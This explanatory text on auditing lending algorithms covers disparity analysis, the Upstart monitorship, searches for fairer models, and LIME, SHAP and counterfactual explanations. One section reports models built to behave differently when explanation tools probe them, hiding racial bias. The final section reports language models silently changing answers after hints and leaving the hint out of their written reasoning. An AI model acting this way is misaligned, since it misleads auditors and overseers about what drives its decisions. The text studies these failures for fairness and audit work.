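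Companies object that access would expose trade secrets and applicants' personal data, and that applicants could use published details to manipulate the system. They also fear that researchers will misread the results, which is reasonable because paired tests can easily go wrong. These objections are much stronger against handing over complete files than against letting approved researchers send a limited number of invented applications to the deployed system, with the employer's real settings. Such a test involves no real applicant's data and reveals only the system's decisions.

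Invented applications would still miss the proxies that vary among real people. To find those, a company could run the researchers' code on its own records and return only totals, as Amsterdam did for journalists, but the researchers would have to trust the company to run it correctly. Without a legal right to access, researchers' access can also be temporary. Pymetrics agreed to let Bommasani and colleagues use its data only until the end of 2025, so anyone who wants to know whether its models have improved must ask the company again.

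## Finding what causes a disparity

Once the lender has confirmed that it approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, it has to find the cause before it can choose a fix. The gap may come from who applies, the label, the inputs, how the model combines them, the threshold, or the loan officers. A new model will not help, for example, if loan officers cause the gap.

### Locating the stage

The cheapest check is to count how many people from each group remain after each step. Suppose the lender later adds a rule that borrowers must have spent a year in their current job, and lets loan officers overturn approvals. In the next quarter it records these figures:

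| | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 400 | |
| Scored above the threshold | 800 (80%) | 264 (66%) | 14 |
| Also met the job rule | 780 (78%) | 256 (64%) | 14 |
| Approved after officers' review | 770 (77%) | 220 (55%) | 22 |

The officers overturned 1% of A's approvals that reached them and 14% of B's, which added eight points to the gap. Retraining the model would not remove those eight points. The job rule may seem harmless only because the model had already refused most people with short job histories. To measure the rule's own effect, the lender should apply it to all 1,400 applicants.

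This kind of test is easier to run on software than on people. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, point out that an investigator can rerun an algorithm on the same cases with altered inputs, which nobody can do with a manager's judgement. The lender can recalculate approvals at another threshold, or fill in missing incomes by another method, and see how much the gap changes. These reruns show what the model does with its inputs, but not why the inputs differ between groups.

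The law firm Relman Colfax used a similar approach when it monitored Upstart, a US company whose model sets prices and approvals for loans from many banks. The firm measured the disparity in the raw risk scores, and then in approvals with and without Upstart's later adjustments (*Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, 2022). Black applicants fared worse on each measure. The firm included only applicants who could have qualified for a loan from at least one bank, so it could attribute the results to Upstart's model and not to the banks' own criteria.

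### Comparing people who are alike

If the gap arises in the model, the next step is to compare applicants who are alike on factors the lender may legitimately consider. Suppose the lender's original approvals break down by income like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 720 of 800 (90%) | 144 of 160 (90%) |
| Lower income | 80 of 200 (40%) | 96 of 240 (40%) |
| All applicants | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

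The lender approves people with similar incomes at the same rate in both groups, so differences in income account for the whole gap. An investigator who left income out might wrongly conclude that the lender treats similar applicants differently. Leaving out a factor can also hide unequal treatment, for example if B's applicants had higher incomes and the lender still approved both groups at the same rate.

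Now suppose the rows showed branch staff's rating of each customer as "strong" or "weak" instead of income. The same numbers would no longer rule out bias by the lender, because staff might have rated B's customers lower than A's customers with the same finances. Comparing people with equal ratings would hide that bias.

A causal diagram, in which each arrow means "influences", makes the difference clearer:

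group → income → decision

group → staff rating → decision

Holding a factor constant removes from the measured disparity any part that arises through that factor. An investigator should therefore ask what influenced a factor before controlling for it. The lender's staff produced the rating, so the investigator should test it as a possible source of bias by comparing the ratings of customers with similar finances. Income is harder to classify because discrimination by employers may have lowered it, but it also affects whether someone can repay.

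If a model does not use race, controlling for every input it does use proves nothing. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) notes that people with identical inputs get identical decisions from such a model, so a full set of controls will always show that race has no effect. When Relman Colfax first measured Upstart's disparities, it did not control for any credit factors. It reasoned that even a legitimate factor might have a less harmful substitute, and that an investigator who had already controlled for the factor would never look for one.

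### Tracing a disparity to miscalibration

Coots and colleagues had unusually good data for finding a cause. It covered 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019 and included every input to the platform's model. The platform had estimated borrowers' race with BISG and their gender from first names. The researchers compared returns across groups, which should be similar if a lender prices risk accurately. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Black borrowers and men therefore got cheaper loans relative to their risk, while women paid too much.

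The researchers then tested possible explanations for the gaps. One was that the platform aimed for lower profits on safer borrowers, but its profit targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest. Another was that these two groups were better at shopping around, but the gaps persisted in a simulation in which everyone took the first loan they requested.

The third explanation, miscalibration, fitted the evidence. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers built their own model from the same inputs, without race or gender. Their model underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and slightly overestimated women's. The platform's own prices showed the same pattern, because among people paying the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

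Adding race and gender to the rebuilt model corrected the miscalibration, but it would have cut Black applicants' approval rate by three percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Coots and colleagues consider such a model illegal under US fair-lending law. They could not say why predictions from the original inputs were miscalibrated for these groups. One possibility is that groups differ in how much help they can get from family and friends in a crisis, which credit files don't record. The audit covered only loans the platform had made, so it could not detect bias in refusals.

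### Testing the inputs and the label

To check whether an input is causing a disparity, most US lenders use drop-one analysis, removing one input at a time and retraining the model. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators, and most of those who described a method named this one. It worked reasonably well for simple models with few inputs. In a model with hundreds of inputs, others can provide much of the same information as the one removed. If postcode and commuting distance overlap in this way, dropping either may barely change the disparity, while dropping both may shrink it considerably. An investigator should therefore remove related inputs together.

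Replacing an input may preserve more of its value than deleting it. Upstart had grouped colleges by their students' average admission-test scores, which critics feared would penalise graduates of historically Black colleges. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor's final report, explains that Upstart switched to graduates' average income. Upstart also split colleges into two groups, those where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial minority and the rest, and compared each college only with others in its group. If graduates' income averaged $40,000 in the first group and $50,000 in the second, a college in the first whose graduates earned $44,000 would count the same as a college in the second whose graduates earned $55,000, since both are 10% above their group's average. Upstart made these changes before the monitor began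 testing, so the monitor's results do not isolate their effect.

A proxy test measures how well a model's inputs predict group membership. Relman Colfax trained models to predict borrowers' sex, and whether they were 62 or older, from Upstart's inputs. It scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only when a model finds most members of a group and wrongly includes few others. Guessing from the groups' historical proportions scored 0.649 for sex and 0.062 for age. With Upstart's inputs, the better of two models scored 0.748 for sex and 0.557 for age. Relman Colfax judged the improvement for sex too small to matter, which is debatable. The inputs clearly revealed age.

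That result alone did not make the inputs unlawful. Lenders usually worry about a "close proxy", an input that helps the model solely or largely because it reveals a protected characteristic. To test for this, the monitor retrained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on older borrowers, each time with and without the suspect inputs. Within each group, an input cannot improve predictions by separating older borrowers from younger ones. The inputs still improved predictions by a small but statistically significant amount in at least one of the two groups, so the monitor concluded that they were probably not just proxies for age. It nevertheless recommended a tighter cap on the year of a borrower's last degree. A cap treats all values beyond a limit as equal, as when a lender counts every account older than ten years as ten years old.

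These tests mainly examine inputs one at a time, but Relman Colfax warns that a complex model can combine harmless-looking inputs into a proxy. An input that passes can also contribute to a disparity, because it can carry information about a group without being a close enough proxy to fail the test.

The label needs its own test because a label can cause bias, as it did in the hospital algorithm. The lender could keep the same inputs and retrain the model to predict failure to repay instead of any late payment. If B's approval rate rises, the old label was contributing to the gap. Even if the gap shrinks, the new label is preferable only if it measures what the lender cares about.

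### Equally accurate models with different disparities

Even if every input and the label are sound, the lender's model is only one of many it could have built. Training involves random choices, such as which files the software uses and in what order, so a second run can produce an equally accurate model that makes different mistakes, which researchers call model multiplicity. The table compares the lender's current model with an invented alternative, using the earlier assumption that a good loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $5,000.

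| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: good loans, bad loans | 720, 80 | 710, 70 |
| Group B: good loans, bad loans | 216, 24 | 226, 34 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,400 | 1,192 | 1,192 |
| Profit | $416,000 | $416,000 |
| Approval rates, A and B | 80%, 60% | 78%, 65% |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The alternative makes the same profit and the same number of mistakes in each group, but passes the four-fifths rule. US lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative. However, it approves 88.8% of A's good borrowers and 94.2% of B's, a gap of 5.4 points. The limit in the lender's record is five points, so the lender would have to reject this alternative or defend changing that limit.

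*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, in practice, some effort will almost certainly uncover a less discriminatory model. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) broadly agree in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* They prove that finding the best alternative can be computationally intractable, but in their experiments, just generating many models sometimes reduced disparities on new data, in some cases with no trade-off. How much a search achieves varies by dataset.

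Multiplicity also makes some decisions arbitrary. The alternative model above would refuse some people from A whom the current model would approve and who would repay. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) derives the probability that a person's result would change from one equally accurate model to another. People for whom this probability is high have a reasonable complaint whichever model the lender picks.

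### Running the search

A search for a fairer model needs a set of candidate models, a limit on how much accuracy they may lose, and data not used to train them. Some lenders interviewed by Black and colleagues build thousands of candidates with different inputs and settings, then choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best.

Sceptics object that such a search could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, answer with a stopping rule: stop when the expected benefit of one more model is less than the cost of training it. The expected benefit is the chance that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by the likely size of the improvement. After t models trained in the same way, one can be 95% confident that this chance is no more than

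1 − ((t − 1)/0.05 + 1)<sup>−1/(t − 1)</sup>

This is about 11% after 61 models and 1% after 1,001. If the best model so far has a gap of 15 points, another model can reduce it by at most 15 points, so the expected gain is at most 1.7 points after 61 models and 0.15 after 1,001. This limit is deliberately cautious because it allows for the next model having no gap at all. In experiments on public credit and housing data, the actual gain from each extra model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models. But the rule covers only repetitions of one training method. A lender that has exhausted that method may still gain more from a new input or label.

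A search may also select a model whose measured gap is small only by chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 20 points, and the lender tests each on a different sample of 1,000 applicants from A and 400 from B. Through random variation alone, the smallest measured gap would be about 13 points. Testing every model on the same applicants reduces this effect, because the models' errors overlap, but does not remove it. The lender should therefore train the models on one set of cases, choose among them using a second, and measure the chosen model's gap on a third set not used before.

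Laufer and colleagues describe an extreme case. Someone who has all the data can write a rule that approves everyone in the old files who repaid and every recent applicant. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old files and has no disparity among recent applicants, but it is useless for lending. They conclude that good results on existing data are not enough to qualify a model as an alternative, and that a court must also judge whether the model is reasonable, for instance whether it is much more complex than the original. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a formal test of whether any better alternative exists, given limited data. Failing to find evidence of one would not prove that none exists.

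### The search at Upstart

Upstart agreed to outside monitoring in December 2020, after the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns about its use of education data. The monitor found that the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, the monitor's own threshold for starting a search for alternative models. It then tried many combinations of Upstart's existing inputs and settings. To qualify, an alternative model could not create a significant disparity for another group, significantly worsen an existing one, or predict risk much less accurately for some groups.

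To set the accuracy limit, the monitor used Upstart's own error measure, on which lower is better. It split past loans into five parts, trained the model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The results varied enough that the average error was uncertain by about 10 points either way, a range with a 68% chance of containing the result of a repeat test. The monitor treated any model within 10 points of the current one as good enough. Two candidates stood out:

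| Change from the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error measure | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models improved the impact ratio for Black applicants, and Model 4 raised every group's ratio to at least 0.90. The monitor favoured Model 2 because Model 4 fell outside the limit. The public report withholds the ratios themselves, so readers cannot weigh Model 2's improvement in fairness against its estimated 3.6% fall in profit. The profit estimates also assume that the current model's predictions are exactly right, although that model appeared to overpredict defaults.

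Upstart's measure combines the risk of default with the risk that borrowers repay early, which costs investors interest. When the monitor looked at default alone, Model 2 performed as well as the current model. Its slightly lower accuracy on the combined measure therefore did not seem to mean more loans to people who could not repay.

In a separate experiment, the monitor trained two simpler models on loans from before December 2018. The fairer model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better than the other model on two of five subsets of the later loans. This suggests that small differences found in testing may not last. However, the monitor had used data from as late as 2021 to decide which inputs to remove, which weakens the evidence.

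Upstart never had to decide on Model 2, because it had updated its own model before the analysis was finished.

### How much accuracy a lender must give up

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's later recommendations but rejected the accuracy limit, and the two sides ended the monitorship in 2024 without agreement. An invented example shows why Upstart rejected the limit. Suppose the current model's errors in five tests are 100, 120, 90, 110 and 130, and an alternative's are 105, 125, 95, 115 and 135. The current model averages 110, give or take about 7, so the alternative's average of 115 falls within the monitor's range. Upstart preferred to compare the models test by test, and in this example the alternative is worse by 5 in every test.

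Upstart's method is better for determining whether an alternative is less accurate. The monitor wanted to know whether the loss was large enough to matter, and the range it used is only a rough guide to that. The range also depends on the amount of testing. With 15 tests instead of five, it would have shrunk from 10 points to about 5, although each lost point would cost the same. A monetary limit on the loss, set before the search, would answer the monitor's question more directly.

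Requiring that an alternative model lose no performance has a serious drawback too. Builders tune the current model to do as well as possible on the chosen measure, so alternatives usually score slightly worse. Relman Colfax warns that under such a rule lenders would rarely if ever adopt an alternative, and the search could become "window-dressing". Some companies in Black and colleagues' interviews tolerate no drop, and one participant had heard modellers treat a change of 0.000001 in an accuracy measure as meaningful. Upstart replies that its investors are unusually sensitive to accuracy and that its stricter approach can still reduce disparities substantially, though the monitor did not verify this.

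The legal wording can support either side. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists versions that require an alternative to be "equally effective", "approximately equally effective", or merely able to serve the same purpose. The fairest standard may be the performance loss a lender already tolerates. Some lenders keep using a model until its performance has dropped by 5%, and such a lender can hardly call a 1% loss unacceptable when the alternative reduces a disparity.

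### Whether the search itself discriminates

Searching for a less discriminatory model requires data on applicants' groups, and many US lenders fear that using such data counts as disparate treatment. The legal risk depends on how they use it, and is clearest when the model takes race as an input. Some newer methods use race only during training, for example by penalising the model when its scores reveal an applicant's group. The most cautious method trains all the candidate models without race and uses race only to compare their results.

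Many lenders give model builders no access to group data. One engineer told Black and colleagues that builders learned only that they had to change a model, and did not see the analysis of what was wrong. Another company gives builders an automatic bias estimate but limits how often they can run it, in case repeated runs amount to using race indirectly. These barriers make the search for a disparity's cause slower and less effective.

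The objection applies in part even to the cautious method, since a lender that picks a model for its racial results has taken race into account. But every applicant still faces the same formula, which does not use their race, and no one is entitled to the model that the first training run happened to produce. Black and colleagues reject the view that using group data in development is inherently disparate treatment, but they found in interviews that fear of that charge is enough to keep many lenders on drop-one analysis. Lenders are also under less pressure to search at all, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate impact from its main fair-lending regulation. A participant at one lender said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review".

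### Disparities across linked systems

A decision often passes through several systems, and a disparity can build up even if each one looks acceptable. Chien and colleagues call this cascading algorithmic bias and name it as a gap in the research. Suppose one system chooses who sees a loan advertisement, a second checks identities, a third scores applications and a fourth looks for fraud. If B's pass rate is 90% of A's at every stage, each system satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the combined ratio is

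0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66

An early system can also make a later one look fair. Suppose the lender shows its advertisement only to people it expects to qualify, reaching 4,000 of 10,000 people in A and 1,500 of 10,000 in B. In each group, one in ten of the people reached applies, and the lender approves 80% of applicants. The scoring model has an impact ratio of 1.0, yet A receives 320 loans and B receives 120. Relman Colfax warns lenders not to be reassured by a test that finds no disparity in approvals if earlier marketing has already screened people out.

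A disparity may also come from another system whose output the model uses as input. Coots and colleagues cite work showing that ordinary credit scores underestimate Black borrowers' risk, and any lender that relies on those scores could repeat the error. Better training by the lender may not correct it. Black and colleagues note that US fair-lending laws do not cover companies that only sell credit scores.

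To find which system causes the disparity, an investigator has to follow the same people through the whole process, then rerun it with one system changed at a time. In the advertising example, the lender could show the advertisement to a random sample of both groups and score everyone who applies as usual. If B's approval rate then falls well below A's, the targeting had been hiding a disparity in the scoring model. If the rates stay equal, the lender can concentrate on its advertising.

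## Explaining a single decision after the fact

An investigator looks for the cause of a disparity across many decisions, but a refused applicant wants to know why they were refused. Many models are too complicated for anyone to find that reason by reading the formula, so researchers have developed methods that explain a decision afterwards, usually by changing the applicant's data and seeing how the output changes.

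To see how these methods work, suppose the lender switches to a model with only three inputs:

score = 0.05 × (income in thousands − 40) − 0.6 × (postcode flag) + 0.1 × (years in job)

The flag is 1 in postcodes where past borrowers often defaulted and 0 elsewhere. The lender approves anyone who scores 0 or more. One applicant earns $42,000, lives in a flagged postcode and has spent three years in her job. She scores 0.10 − 0.60 + 0.30 = −0.20, so the lender refuses her.

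### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It approximates a complicated model with a simple formula that only has to work for cases like the one in question. The software first creates many invented applicants by altering the real applicant's data, and runs the lender's model on each of them. It then fits a simple formula g to the resulting scores, choosing the weights that minimise

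Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an invented applicant, f is the lender's model, and π(z) is a weight that increases with z's resemblance to the real applicant. The user also limits how many inputs g may contain so that a person can read g.

The lender's model is already a simple formula, so LIME would recover its weights: 0.05 per thousand dollars, −0.6 for the flag and 0.1 per year. With a more complicated model, the answer depends on how far the invented applicants differ from the real one. Suppose income above $45,000 earned no extra points. If LIME sampled only incomes from $40,000 to $44,000, it would find the correct weight of 0.05. If it sampled incomes evenly from $32,000 to $52,000 and counted them equally, it would find about 0.036, which is wrong at every income. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a model behaves irregularly even close to the applicant, there may be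 no simple formula that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well g fits and reporting that to the user.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP starts from the average score, reveals the applicant's data one item at a time, and records how much each item changes the expected score. The order can matter, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

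φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

φ<sub>i</sub> is the contribution of input i, M is the number of inputs, and f(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in the set S are known. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

For a formula like the lender's, if the inputs are unrelated to each other, this reduces to the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average:

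| Input | Applicant | Average | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 42 | 44 | 0.05 × (42 − 44) = −0.10 |
| Postcode flag | 1 | 0.3 | −0.6 × (1 − 0.3) = −0.42 |
| Years in job | 3 | 4 | 0.1 × (3 − 4) = −0.10 |

The average score is 0.42, and the three values add up to −0.62, which gives the applicant's score of −0.20. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a prediction meets three conditions. The values and the average must add up to the prediction, a missing input must get a value of zero, and the value assigned to an input must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more.

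The proof does not determine whom to compare the applicant with. Suppose the lender compares her only with people in flagged postcodes, who earn $38,000 on average and have also spent four years in their jobs. The postcode's value becomes zero because everyone in the comparison has the flag. Income's value becomes +0.20, and the only input that still counts against her is her time in the job. Both sets of values are correct, but the second hides the proxy's effect.

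SHAP also splits effects that inputs produce jointly. A different model might subtract 0.6 only from people who have the flag and have spent less than five years in their job. If 30% of applicants have the flag, half have spent less than five years in their job, and the two are unrelated, SHAP assigns about −0.32 to the postcode and −0.20 to the job for an applicant who meets both conditions. The applicant can't tell from these figures that changing either one would remove the whole penalty.

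### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a person's data that would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed giving people these explanations because they suggest what to do next and require no understanding of the model. Counterfactual fairness, by contrast, requires that the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group.

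The refused applicant needs another 0.2 points. Either an income of $46,000 or five years in the job would be enough. She would score 0.40 if her postcode were not flagged. All three explanations are true, but only the one about her postcode reveals the proxy.

To find a counterfactual, software searches for altered data x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's real data, y′ is the score they need and d is the distance between the real and altered data. The software raises λ until the score is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by its median absolute deviation, the typical distance of people's values from the median. If this is $8,000 for income and two years for time in the job, the distances are 4/8 = 0.5 and 2/2 = 1, so the income change is closer. For the postcode flag the calculation breaks down. Most applicants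 have a flag of 0, so the median absolute deviation is zero and the software would have to divide by it. Someone at the lender must choose another scale, and that choice can determine whether the applicant hears about her postcode.

Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, college grades and entrance exam scores. They asked what changes to these inputs would have given each student an average prediction. The first results included fractional values for race and, for one student, a college grade average of −1.6. The results became realistic after the researchers allowed only the two recorded values for race and rescaled the distances. The method never changed a White student's race, but for a Black student with a college average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the closest counterfactual was an average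 of 3.4, an exam score of 33.4 and being White.

### Why one explanation cannot establish bias

The law-school result shows that the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the predictions were independent of race, because it describes only one way to change a prediction. Wachter and colleagues make this distinction, and they expect large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than individual explanations do.

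The limitation would remain even if the lender gave the applicant every possible counterfactual. Suppose 180 of the 1,000 applicants in group A live in flagged postcodes, compared with 240 of the 400 in group B. If the same proportions hold among people with the applicant's income and time in the job, the lender approves 82% of those from A and 40% of those from B. Suppose instead that 30% of each group live in flagged postcodes. The lender then approves 70% of such people from either group. The overall averages, the applicant's score, her SHAP values and her three counterfactuals are the same in both cases, so she could not tell from even a complete and truthful account of her refusal which case applies.

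An explanation of one decision can't show a disparity, because a disparity is a fact about many decisions. To find one, someone has to compare the person affected with similar people from other groups. With the hospital algorithm, for example, an accurate explanation of one patient's score could have listed diagnoses and past spending, which would all have looked medically sensible.

### What individual explanations can reveal

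Supporters reply that individual explanations expose faults that overall statistics miss, and there is good evidence for this. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the messages held back from training. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The accuracy figure did not reveal that the model would fail on messages from elsewhere.

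An explanation can give someone investigating bias a similar lead. The refused applicant's SHAP values point to her postcode, whereas a table of approval rates would show only that a gap exists. If several refused applicants from B compare their explanations and find the same postcode flag in all of them, they have good reason to ask the lender who lives in the flagged postcodes.

Researchers also use counterfactuals to test for differences between groups. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that compare how much people in different groups would have to change to get a favourable decision. For the lender, a flagged applicant needs $12,000 more income than an otherwise identical applicant without the flag (0.6/0.05 = 12). If the flag falls mainly on B, this difference is a useful measure of the extra burden.

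Comparing groups by the average change their members would need for approval can mislead, because the average usually covers only the people refused. Suppose a lender refuses ten people from group A, each of whom needs $10,000 more income. It refuses 100 people from group B, which is the same size; ten of them need $10,000 more and 90 need $2,000 more. The average shortfall is $10,000 for A and $2,800 for B, so B seems better off even though the lender refuses ten times as many of its members.

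Comparing the advice that two people receive is even less reliable, because one person can have several valid counterfactuals. The refused applicant in the example above has three, so two people with exactly her data could receive different advice. Ezzeddine and colleagues treat such a difference as a sign of bias. In their example, two applicants have similar finances, but one is told to earn 10,000 more and the other to find a co-signer and improve their credit score. A fair comparison would cover all the options open to each person. Individual explanations are useful for deciding what to test, and a large collection of them can support a test if the investigator also knows which group each person belongs to.

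### Explanations that disagree

Different methods can give different impressions of the same decision without any of them being wrong. In LIME's formula, one more year in the job counts twice as much as another $1,000 of income, but the SHAP values for the two inputs are equal. A counterfactual might mention income alone. Each method describes a slightly different aspect of the decision, and an applicant who receives only one explanation is unlikely to know which aspect it describes.

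LIME can also give different weights on a second run because it creates its invented applicants at random. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the way they weighted those applicants made the method fairly robust to this. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the sampling creates uncertainty that users should not overlook. A lender can repeat the calculation and report how much LIME's weights vary.

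*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) measures how much counterfactuals vary when they come from one version of DiCE, a program that changes randomly chosen inputs until the decision flips. Changing DiCE's random starting point caused more variation than changing the model's. Switching to another version of DiCE made an even bigger difference.

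### Models built to mislead LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP both rely on invented data, and a dishonest company can exploit this. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that behave differently when someone is generating an explanation:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real person's data, and ψ(x) if it looks invented

Here f is a model that decides entirely by race or gender, and ψ is a harmless-looking model. LIME and SHAP create unrealistic combinations of values, so the data they generate is often easy to tell apart from real data. The researchers trained an ordinary classifier to do this.

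In the main experiment, ψ used a single innocuous input. The middle columns of the table show how often the attack displaced race or gender as the most important input in the explanation. The last column shows how often the model disguised to fool SHAP made the same decision about real cases as the openly biased model.

| Data | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Decisions unchanged (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
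| COMPAS defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| US communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models designed to hide their bias from LIME reproduced every biased decision. SHAP was harder to mislead because its values must add up to the prediction, and hiding bias from it changed 9% to 25% of the real decisions. When ψ used two innocuous inputs, the attack on SHAP succeeded in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of community cases. Later attempts to defend both methods include *SHLIME* (2025).

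An auditor could have caught these models without a better explanation method. The biased COMPAS model rated every Black defendant high risk and nobody else, so counting its real decisions by race would have exposed it. The attack hides the bias only on the artificial data that LIME and SHAP generate, so regulators who accept LIME or SHAP results as proof of fairness are giving up the check that this attack cannot defeat.

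### Choosing a convenient counterfactual

A company can mislead someone more easily with counterfactuals because it doesn't have to alter its model. The lender can tell the refused applicant about her income and leave out her postcode. Hinns and colleagues call this cherry-picking when the company has a stated rule for choosing explanations and reports one that the rule does not rank first.

In one invented example, a bank refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 on a temporary contract. Changing two facts would get her the loan: being a man and earning €28,000. Changing three others would also work: earning €26,000, having a permanent contract and being a year older. If the bank has promised to report the explanation with the fewest changes, it must reveal that her gender matters. But if it hasn't yet announced a rule, it can choose one that measures the total size of the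 changes on a common scale. The distances are then 1.044 for the first explanation and 1.025 for the second, so the bank can truthfully call the second one closer.

Hinns and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could detect such a choice in a standard set of US income data. They used a provider that claimed to report the fewest changes but secretly avoided any change to sex, marital status or family relationship. An auditor who checked the first ten people found nothing wrong, but eight of the first 100 had received an explanation that broke the stated rule.

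Even that check requires the provider's code and random settings. When the researchers varied those settings, the explanations that avoided sensitive inputs needed fewer changes on average in 25 of 100 comparisons, so the high quality of an explanation is not evidence that it is honest. An auditor who reproduces an explanation also can't tell how many others the provider generated and discarded.

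Hinns and colleagues conclude that rules set in advance will work better than detection afterwards. An industry standard could fix the method, the distance measure and the random settings before anyone sees the results. A more direct safeguard against bias would be to require lenders to report any single change to a protected characteristic or known proxy that would reverse the decision. The refused applicant would then learn that a different postcode would have reversed hers, whichever explanation the lender preferred.

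### Advice that stops working

A counterfactual can be accurate and still be bad advice, because it assumes that everything else stays the same. The refused applicant learns that she needs to earn $46,000 and finds a new job at that salary. Her time in the job falls from three years to zero, so her new score is 0.30 − 0.60 + 0 = −0.30, which is worse than before. In a new job, she would need to earn $52,000 to be approved.

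Explanations of complex models can also mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that advises a 32-year-old to increase her savings from $4,000 to $14,000. She saves $5,000 a year and reapplies at 34, assuming that the advice still holds at her new age and that saving more than $14,000 would not hurt. Neither assumption is safe with a complex model. The model might approve an applicant with $14,000 in savings and refuse the same applicant with $15,000, and the original explanation would still be formally correct.

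SHAP values can be misread in similar ways. Günther and colleagues describe a heart-disease model in which the SHAP value for age is higher among older patients, so a doctor might conclude that predicted risk rises with age. But for the patient in their example, raising the age while keeping everything else fixed lowers the prediction. Changing the age also changes the SHAP values of the other inputs, and a chart of the SHAP values for age does not show those changes.

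Günther and colleagues propose attaching an "explanation card" that states when the advice remains valid. In an example based on German credit data, the model rejects an applicant with no savings. The card advises saving 100 Deutschmarks and says that any higher amount will also work, provided the applicant does not open a checking account. It warns that a new job or more dependants could change the result. Such cards would prevent some wasted effort, but they require the lender to know its model well and keep it unchanged until the applicant returns.

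### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write its own explanation. If a lender asks it to reason through an application before deciding, it may produce several paragraphs about income and debts. LIME and SHAP calculate their results from changes in a model's output, but this written reasoning is part of the output and may leave out factors that influenced the decision. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects the real influences on the answer.

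To test whether a model's explanation reveals what influenced its answer, researchers often ask the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models justified their altered answers without acknowledging the influence. The problem persists in newer models trained to reason at length. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention the hint, with disclosure rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which the disclosure rate was under 20% for models trained by reinforcement learning.

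These rates vary with the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews an experiment in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but the experiment used only one type of hint and one set of exam questions. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) examined 15 models and found that whether they disclosed a hint depended on where it appeared and how directly it stated a preference. Telling OpenAI's GPT-OSS to reason for longer increased disclosure but did not remove these differences. A single faithfulness score is therefore of little use to someone who plans to use the model in another setting.

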